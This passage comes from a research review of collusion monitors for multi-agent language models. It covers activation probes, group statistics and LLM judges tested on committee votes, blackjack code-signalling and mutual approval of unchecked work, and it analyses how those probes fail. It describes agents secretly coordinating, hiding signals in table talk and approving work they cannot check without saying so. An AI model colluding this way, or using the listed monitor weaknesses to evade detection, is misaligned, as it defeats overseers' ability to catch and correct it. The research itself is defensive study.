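where s₍₁₎ is the highest score. The team proved that thresholds on these two are equivalent to generalised likelihood ratio tests if the scores are independent and normally distributed. Peak Suspicion assumes that one member of the colluding group stands out from a known baseline. Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents collude and estimates the baseline from the scores, which is why it ignores a shift that affects everyone. The independence assumption is doubtful for agents that have all read the same discussion.

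The other three statistics are less closely tied to the theory. The Asymmetry Probe is a small classifier that uses the mean, variance, range and split of the scores. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and trains a classifier on their full activations. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores.

As Mohsin and Rahman note, none of the tested statistics adapts to the number of colluders. The theory does allow for this. For any group size k, the best-fitting group is always the k agents with the highest scores, so the overseer doesn't have to search through a million groups. It can compute

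k(n − k) × (mean of the top k − mean of the rest)² / (2nσ²)

for each k from 2 to n − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and take the largest value. For 20 agents, that means 18 calculations.

The same difficulty arises when combining scores over time. If agents rarely collude but their scores jump when they do, the overseer should use each agent's highest score so far. If they collude constantly and their scores rise only slightly, it should add up each agent's scores.

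### How well the group statistics worked

For all four models, the AUROC was 1.00 on committees from fields left out of the probe's training. The next table gives the best and worst of the five statistics on the other tasks. For gpt-oss, the workplace figures cover only three of the six tasks, because every attempt at collusion in the other three ended in a refusal or failed the team's checks.

| Model | Workplace tasks: best | Workplace tasks: worst | Blackjack: best | Blackjack: worst |
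|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The blackjack results of 0.99 to 1.00 are striking because blackjack differs most from the committees. But an operator has to pick a statistic before knowing how well each one works. Activation Alignment was the best statistic for gpt-oss in blackjack and the worst for DeepSeek. The operator could avoid choosing by raising an alarm whenever any of the five statistics crossed its threshold, but this could produce up to five times as many false alarms.

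At a 1% false alarm rate, the best statistic caught only 38% of collusion in the workplace tasks with Llama, the model on which detection worked best. In blackjack, Activation Alignment caught all the collusion. These figures are optimistic because 20 control games are too few to measure a 1% false alarm rate. A monitor that raised no alarms in those games could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 14%, at a 95% confidence level.

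Accumulating evidence over several rounds might improve recall. The team's theoretical framework, HELIOS, includes a method that works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nobody is colluding. The monitor starts with a stake of W₀ = 1 and updates it each round:

Wₜ = Eₜ × Wₜ₋₁

Eₜ is large when the scores look suspicious, but its expected value is at most 1 if all the agents are honest. In that case, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitor runs, so the monitor can raise an alarm at 100. This guarantee depends on knowing how honest agents score in the monitor's setting, which is hard to establish for a new task. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests of the method to future work.

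Larger groups were harder to monitor on the workplace tasks. With eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, Peak Suspicion's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.51, and Deception Split's from 0.88 to 0.58. Some decline is expected because the highest of eight honest scores tends to be higher than the highest of four. But for normally distributed scores, the average maximum rises only from about 1.0 to 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, which seems too little to explain a drop to chance. In blackjack, every statistic still had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

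An outside test found a much weaker signal on the committee scenarios. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, with 100 honest and 100 collusive prompts. The AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66, and fell in eight of nine layers on scenarios new to the probe. Model size may explain part of the difference from 1.00. The outside test also counted every agent instructed to collude as a colluder, whereas Rose and colleagues discarded runs in which the colluders failed to coordinate.

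The same test revealed a problem with the benchmark. A classifier that saw only the words of the system prompts could clearly separate the two conditions, mainly because the collusion prompts named the option to push for. Rose and colleagues argue that the probe must reflect how each agent understands its role, because they gave all four agents the same final user prompt. But a colluder's secret instructions are in its system prompt, which the model processes before every message, so the probe might be detecting those instructions. Mohsin and Rahman tested this possibility with decliners.

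As a check, the team trained a probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance. This rules out some errors in the procedure, but the check couldn't have detected the problem with the instructions, because no honest agent had received them.

The blackjack games also hint that the probes detect something other than successful coordination. If the code works, the partner should bet more when the cards are favourable. The correlation between its bets and the card count averaged 0.42, compared with about zero for everyone else. But it ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 and was above 0.5 in only 11 of the 20 games. The team checked the other nine and found that the colluders were still attempting the scheme. One statistic had an AUROC of 1.00, which means it ranked every colluding game, including the failed attempts, above every control game. It therefore can't depend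 on the partner having understood the signals.

Differences between prompts may be an even simpler explanation for Activation Alignment's results. All four players in a control game have the same kind of prompt, but two of the players in a collusion game have long, unusual instructions. Those instructions could make the two players' activations less similar to the others', however they play.

### Judges that read the conversation

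The team also had language models judge the blackjack games from the table talk alone. Some judges received no details of the threat, some received a description of card counting, and others received both the description and examples.

| Judge | What it was given | Collusion games flagged | Control games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No details | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of card counting | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
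| Qwen3-32B | Description and blackjack examples | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Committee examples | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No details | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No details | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of card counting | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and blackjack examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Committee examples | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

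Without details, the judges flagged almost nothing or almost everything. But Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes once it had relevant examples, even though the examples used different codes. The table talk therefore did contain evidence of collusion, but the judges needed to know what to look for.

Rose and colleagues consider the last row the fairest comparison, because the probes had also learned only from committees. In that row, Claude caught 55% of the collusion games. However, Claude saw only the public conversation, while the probes read activations from agents that had just processed their secret instructions. An operator with access to those activations could usually read the prompts too, and would find the collusion there immediately. A probe would be much more valuable for catching collusion that isn't in any agent's instructions.

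### Collusion that nobody asked for

To test this, the team used an environment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits message length, so neither agent can send enough of its work for the other to check it properly. Sometimes an agent approves the work anyway. In 48 runs with Qwen3-32B, the team counted 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive.

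| Statistic | AUROC on uninstructed collusion |
|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 |

The three statistics that use only the probe's scores did no better than guessing, so the direction learned from the committees apparently did not transfer. The two that did better use the agents' full activations, which also reflect what the agents wrote. For instance, if one agent approves the work and the other rejects it, their activations will differ whether or not anyone is colluding. A classifier trained on the messages alone would show how much of the 0.73 differences in what the agents wrote can explain.

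Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications for their verdicts and their reflections on them, and found that an agent mentioned colluding in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. If the agents really were colluding, an overseer who relied on their explanations would have missed nearly all of it. But the team acknowledges that the agents may just have been careless. The team also counted a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded, although its own definition requires two. Agents that approve work they can't check are a problem for the operator either way, but a probe for secret agreements shouldn't be expected to detect carelessness.

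A second experiment imitated the message board incident with gpt-oss-120b. Only four agents shared a solution across 1,152 runs with four agents each. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but with so few positive cases, an uninformative detector's AUROC would typically vary by about 0.14 on either side of 0.5. The probe also came from a different model, Qwen3-32B, and the team cut off its extra dimensions to make it fit gpt-oss-120b. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to store the same information in the same dimensions, so even a reliable 0.74 would be difficult to interpret.

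### Whether the probes read what colluders think of each other

None of the five statistics tests whether one colluder represents the other's plans. Each agent's label indicates only whether that agent is a colluder. Combining the scores reveals a pattern across the group, but each score is a separate reading of one agent's role. Two agents that each received secret instructions but knew nothing of each other could produce the same four scores as a coordinated pair.

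Activation Alignment compares agents with one another, but two agents can have similar activations because they are processing similar text. Even opponents can share activity, as the chaser and the explorer did.

An earlier version of the paper addressed the question more directly by comparing how the counter's partner and the honest players processed the same message from the counter in 39 blackjack hands. The average score was 0.29 for the partner and −1.41 for the honest players. Rose and colleagues suggest that the model distinguishes decoding a hidden signal from just reading the words. However, the partner's activations already reflect its secret instructions, which could raise its score on any text. The comparison should also include messages from the honest players. If the partner scores just as high on those, decoding doesn't explain the difference.

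A more direct test would train a probe on the partner's activations to predict the card count the counter is trying to convey. The experimenters give the counter this count, so the label is exact. They would need to hide the cards from the partner, which could otherwise work out the count itself. A probe that succeeded on the partner but failed on an honest player reading the same message would have found information about what the counter knows, but not about what the counter intends to do.

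The committees could be used to test whether a probe can read one agent's representation of another's intentions. Suppose agent 1 always receives the same instruction to collude, while the experimenters script agent 2's private reply so that it sometimes agrees to help and sometimes backs out. The label is whether agent 2 will support the target option. The probe reads agent 1's activations before the public discussion begins, using only runs in which agent 1 later votes for the target. Agent 1's instructions and vote are then the same in every run, so the probe can't use them to predict what agent 2 will do. An input baseline trained on the private reply would show whether the network stores more than the reply's wording. Replies that agree or refuse indirectly would make the test harder to pass on wording alone.

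If such a probe worked, an overseer could collect 12 readings from a committee of four instead of four scores, one for what each agent expects of each other agent. Two colluders should expect each other's support before either has said anything in public, and the honest members should have no such expectation. That pattern would be better evidence of an agreement than two high scores, and it could appear even if nobody had instructed the agents to collude. It could also have an innocent explanation, since two members who share a professional background might predict each other's votes.

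## Whether collusion probes read an instruction or a decision

An agent that follows secret instructions to collude differs from an honest agent in at least two ways, since it has the instructions in its context and has decided to act on them. In Rose and colleagues' experiments, every colluder had received such instructions and no honest agent had, so a probe could have separated the two groups just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman point out this flaw and find it again in AcMAS, a detector from *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) that flags agents whose activations diverge from a prototype of normal ones. The flaw matters because an agent that refuses a request to collude has done what its operator would want, so flagging it is a false alarm.

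To tell the possibilities apart, Mohsin and Rahman reran the 50 committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B playing every agent. Committees of three to eight members talk for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a target option. At some point in the first three rounds, one or more members receive a private brief telling them to steer the committee toward the target without being noticed. If several members are briefed, they also share a private channel.

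Some of the briefed agents are decliners, which receive the colluders' brief and invitation word for word, plus a note that they have "decided not to go along with it", and then refuse in the private channel. The experimenters also included agents that a poor monitor might flag as colluders, such as members who coordinate privately for an honest reason and members who openly say they prefer the target. They wrote every instruction in five wordings and tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings absent from its training data.

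### What each comparison can show

Mohsin and Rahman name five things that can differ between two agents:

- I: the agent's context contains an instruction to collude
- N: the context also contains the note of refusal
- G: the agent holds a collusive goal, from an instruction or from its training
- D: the agent decides to act on that goal
- W: the weights of its network

What the agent writes, X, depends on G and D. The activations that a probe reads are then

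h = φ_W(context, X)

where φ_W is the computation that the weights W carry out. If two groups differ in several of these variables, a probe may separate them by any one, and its AUROC can't show which.

| Groups compared | Differ in | What a probe may be reading |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | I, G, D | Instruction, goal or decision |
| Colluders and decliners | N, G, D | Note of refusal, goal or decision |
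| Colluders and decliners, with the brief and private messages removed | X | What the agents wrote in public |
| Colluders that acted on the brief and colluders that did not | D | Decision |
| Agents with the same prompt that chose to join or to refuse | D | Decision |
| Agents with a collusive goal or an honest one trained into their weights | W, G, D | Goal, decision or some other trace of training |

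Even the comparisons in which only D differs are imperfect, because the experimenters did not assign the decision at random. For example, if agents join more readily when the motive is persuasive, a probe could learn to recognise persuasive motives rather than the decision.

### Colluders and decliners

A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method did no better than guessing at separating agents that colluded from agents that declined to, with an AUROC of 0.46. AcMAS did little better. Its code is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step, which flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary members. Both detectors responded to agents that had received a private brief, whatever the agents did with it.

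Colluders were easy to separate from ordinary members. A classifier with no access to the network, using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size, separated them with an AUROC of 0.883. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.542 when separating colluders from decliners.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar weakness in probes for prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in something an agent reads, such as an email. Seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. When ordinary probes were shown the same moment of the same task without the injection, the typical probe still raised an alarm 80% of the time. Adding such harmless counterparts to the training data reduced this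 to 17% in applications the probe had been trained on. However, the labels mark whether an agent has read an injection, not whether it obeys.

Mohsin and Rahman tried the same remedy, training a "hard-negative" probe with decliners and the other look-alikes among its negative examples. It separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00, and at a 1% false alarm rate it caught 86% of all attempts to collude before the vote.

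But the note of refusal appears only in the decliners' prompts, so the probe could succeed by checking for a brief without a note. When the experimenters removed the brief and the private messages from the context and reran the network on the same public messages, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell from about 1.00 to 0.75 in a second task, in which agents review computer code, and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models. So the removed text accounts for most of the perfect score, though perhaps for less of it in the larger models.

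This test can't show whether the probe had been reading the brief or a decision based on it, because removing the brief also removes the agent's reason to collude. When the network processes the agent's message again without the brief, its activations can reflect the earlier decision only through the words of the public discussion.

A better test compares colluders that received the same prompt but behaved differently. The hard-negative probe flagged 90% of episodes in which colluders acted, 59% of those in which they neither made a private agreement nor voted for the target, and 5% of those with decliners. The probe's output therefore depends partly on what agents do, but the probe will often flag an agent that ignores the brief without refusing it.

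Kumar found the same problem in single models. A probe that detects instructions can still be useful if the overseer can't see those instructions, for instance after someone has hacked an agent. The probe also does more than match words. At the same false alarm rate, a simple text classifier that was given the agents' prompts and private messages caught only 49% of collusion attempts, because it was tested on wordings it had not seen.

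### Scoring after the outcome

A monitor that scores a committee after it has voted can read the result of the vote. Mohsin and Rahman counted collusion as successful when every colluder voted for the target. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 without using a network, but it found nothing before the vote. The scores of two language models that judged the discussions were also lower before the vote, at 0.67 compared with 0.97 after it.

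According to Mohsin and Rahman, the committee results of Rose and colleagues have this flaw too. Rose and colleagues also kept only collusion runs in which both colluders had voted for the target, which would have made collusion especially easy to detect for a monitor that looked for those votes. Scoring before the vote and including failed attempts would fix this.

Scoring before the vote is harder for monitors that read the discussion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target before the vote, which left these monitors almost nothing to find. Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. At a 1% false alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of all attempts, but none of the attempts with no public argument for the target. The hard-negative probe caught 77% of those attempts.

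The probe's advantage here comes largely from access to the brief, so it doesn't show that the text monitors are bad at analyzing the text they see. The silent attempts were also less dangerous, since the published percentages imply that only about 14% of them succeeded, compared with about 78% of the others. Some of the silent colluders that the probe caught may have received the brief and done little about it.

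### Agents that decide for themselves

Decliners don't really make a decision, because the experimenters tell them they have already made one. Mohsin and Rahman therefore gave other agents the collusion brief and told them that going along with it was their own choice. They counted the 1,802 agents that agreed in private or voted for the target as joining, and 560 as refusing. Luikham used a similar design with a single model. Agents like these help with the shortage of clearly labelled examples that Smith and colleagues describe, although the idea of deceiving still comes from the brief.

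A probe trained to separate joiners from refusers can't succeed by detecting the brief, since both groups have it. The main version of this "decision probe" used only the 674 joiners that had both agreed in private and voted for the target.

| Agents compared | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners and refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and decliners | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and decliners, with the brief and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |

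Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the decision is present in the activations. The decision probe's score of 0.93 supports this to some extent, because the probe was trained without any notes of refusal. But it could have achieved its other two scores even if the network represented only decisions that the agent had already put into words.

When the context is complete, it usually includes the agent's own private reply, in which it has just stated its decision to take part or refuse. The probe that scored 0.98 may therefore be reading back that answer. The decision probe's most common false alarms fit this explanation, since they came from honest agents that had agreed to coordinate in private. Mohsin and Rahman accept that the decision probe detects private agreement more than hidden intent.

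The 0.73 has the opposite limitation. Without the brief and private messages, the network processes only an honest prompt and the public discussion, so anything the probe finds must be recoverable from that text. Even so, a probe trained on free choices picks up these traces better than the hard-negative probe does. A text classifier trained on the same public messages would show whether reading activations adds anything.

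A committee with only one briefed member has no private channel, so that member never announces its choice. If the decision probe could distinguish lone briefed members who join the collusion from those who refuse, before they argue for either option, that would be much stronger evidence that it reads a decision. The probe may well fail this test, because Luikham found almost no sign of spontaneous deception in the activations before the model began its answer.

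### A goal trained into the weights

The experimenters also removed the instruction. They trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a network. One was trained on messages from colluders that had acted on their instruction, with the instruction deleted, and the other on messages from honest coordinators. They then ran committees on ten new scenarios, giving every member the same honest prompt. Members with the collusive adapter voted for the target 96% of the time, and members with the honest adapter never did.

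The next table gives the AUROC for separating members with the two adapters. The later rows are limited first to messages written before the group had revealed its aim in public, and then to messages written before it had revealed its aim in either channel.

| Messages used | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| All public messages | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| Before any of the group argued for the target in public | 0.991 | 0.891 |
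| Before any of the group argued for the target in public or in private | 0.970 | 0.668 |

Since no prompt mentioned collusion, the hard-negative probe must respond to something besides an instruction. It also did better than two monitors that read the public messages, which scored 0.762 and 0.807. The last row is important because it excludes private messages that could have revealed the plan, but the decision probe's result there is too uncertain to be useful, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.79.

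Mohsin and Rahman warn that the probes may be detecting a trace of the training messages. The collusive adapter was trained on colluders' messages, and the probes were trained on activations from colluders writing similar messages. The adapter might reproduce some feature of colluders' writing, such as a guarded tone, and the probes might respond to that feature even if the network has no goal. The honest adapter controls for the general effects of extra training but not for this possibility. The hidden-goal test by Hollinsworth and colleagues left a similar doubt.

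It would help to train a third adapter on members who argue for the target and openly say why. Their arguments would resemble the colluders', but they would not be hiding their reasons. If the probes scored this adapter as low as the honest one, a leftover style of argument would be a less likely explanation for the colluding adapter's higher scores.

The probes were also unreliable as alarms, despite the high AUROC. With its threshold from the earlier committees, the hard-negative probe flagged every group with the collusive adapter, but also 21% of groups with the honest adapter and 28% of groups with the original weights. The decision probe raised no false alarms on those two controls but caught only 14% of the collusive groups.

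It is also unknown whether such probes can detect collusion that arises without a brief or special training. On released episodes from the environment in which two agents approve each other's work, the hard-negative approach scored 0.50, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89. The agents in those episodes discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues' count of only 2 in 229 rounds doesn't contradict this, because it excluded the messages the agents sent each other.

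### Erasing the signal and raising a live alarm

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether the network uses what the probe reads by erasing the probe's direction from the activations of colluders as they wrote. The share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26% (95% interval 18 to 35%). When they erased a random direction instead, the share was 43%. Adding the probe's direction to decliners' activations did not make them collude, even when the addition was strong enough to garble their text.

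They suggest, as an interpretation, that the direction represents an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused. This interpretation would explain why the probe flags agents that have the brief but don't act on it, and why the probe responds to a goal in the weights. But the erasure result also fits a simpler account. If the direction helped the network keep track of its instructions, erasing it would also make colluders less effective.

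The experimenters also ran the hard-negative probe as a live alarm during the discussion. It caught 93% of attempts, with false alarms in 0.8% of honest episodes. It typically went off in the same round the brief arrived. The probe was probably responding to the brief, since the agent had not had much chance to act by then, though an operator would welcome such an early warning.

Mohsin and Rahman named the suspects using a statistic that, unlike Deception Split, adapts to the number of colluders. The group it identified before the vote matched the true colluders exactly, but on this benchmark it mostly identifies the agents that have the brief.

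None of these results shows that one colluder represents another's plans. Some agents in the benchmark could help test this, because they receive the brief with a note that nobody else has it. In layers deeper than the ones the experimenters chose, probes flagged almost all of these solo deceivers, so whatever the probes detect there doesn't require a partner. If a probe scored paired colluders well above solo deceivers, the difference might come from a representation of the partner, but it might also come from the note, which only the solo deceivers receive.

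### When collusion is rare

About a third of the episodes in the main test set were attempts to collude. In ordinary use, collusion would presumably be much rarer. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 episodes are collusive. The best version of the decision probe has a recall of 0.45 at a 1% false alarm rate, so the operator can expect

0.45 × 20 = 9 catches

0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 12 then comes from a collusive episode, and the probe misses 11 others. The table shows the same calculation for both probes and for a stricter threshold.

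| Probe | False alarm rate | Recall | Expected catches | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1% | 0.45 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Decision | 0.1% | 0.24 | 5 | 10 | 32% |
| Hard-negative | 1% | 0.86 | 17 | 100 | 15% |
| Hard-negative | 0.1% | 0.70 | 14 | 10 | 58% |

With a stricter threshold, each alarm is more likely to be correct, but the decision probe misses three-quarters of the collusion. More training examples are unlikely to solve this, because the probe's recall barely changed when Mohsin and Rahman trained it on increasing numbers of joiners.

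The false alarm rates are also uncertain. The 0.1% threshold is based on about four false alarms among 3,894 honest episodes. In a workplace where agents often coordinate in private for good reasons, the decision probe would probably raise more false alarms. When the experimenters moved the hard-negative probe between committees and code review without resetting its threshold, its false alarm rate rose from 1% to between 2.5% and 4%. At 4%, the 10,000 episodes would produce about 400 false alarms.

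Kale and Vishwanath treat a probe as a first filter that sends suspicious cases to a slower, more resource-intensive check. For collusion, the hard-negative probe may be the better filter, even though it reads the decision less directly, because it would miss about 3 of the 20 collusive episodes instead of 11. The later check could clear agents that received a brief but did not act on it. It would need to examine prompts, private messages or votes, since the public discussion often contains no evidence.

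### A checklist for collusion monitors

Mohsin and Rahman turn their controls into a checklist for any collusion monitor, including one that reads text. Researchers who have kept their transcripts can do some of the checks without running the agents again, such as moving the scoring point and trying a classifier on message length. The checks that use decliners, free choices or trained-in goals require new episodes.

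| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score every attempt before the outcome is known | The monitor reads the votes |
| Include agents that receive the instruction and decline it | The monitor detects who received the instruction |
| Remove the instruction from the context and score again | The monitor relies on the brief or the note of refusal |
| Compare agents that have the same prompt and make different decisions | The monitor reads the prompt and not the choice |
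| Train a baseline on position, length and similar features | The monitor may need no information from the network |
| Measure how much the best reader of the public discussion could detect | A lead over text monitors reflects missing evidence in the text |
| Test agents with a trained-in goal and no instruction | The monitor detects only instructions |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with intervals and enough honest episodes | A high AUROC hides an alarm that is useless in practice |
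| Set thresholds using unseen wordings and new tasks | The false alarm rate is higher than promised |
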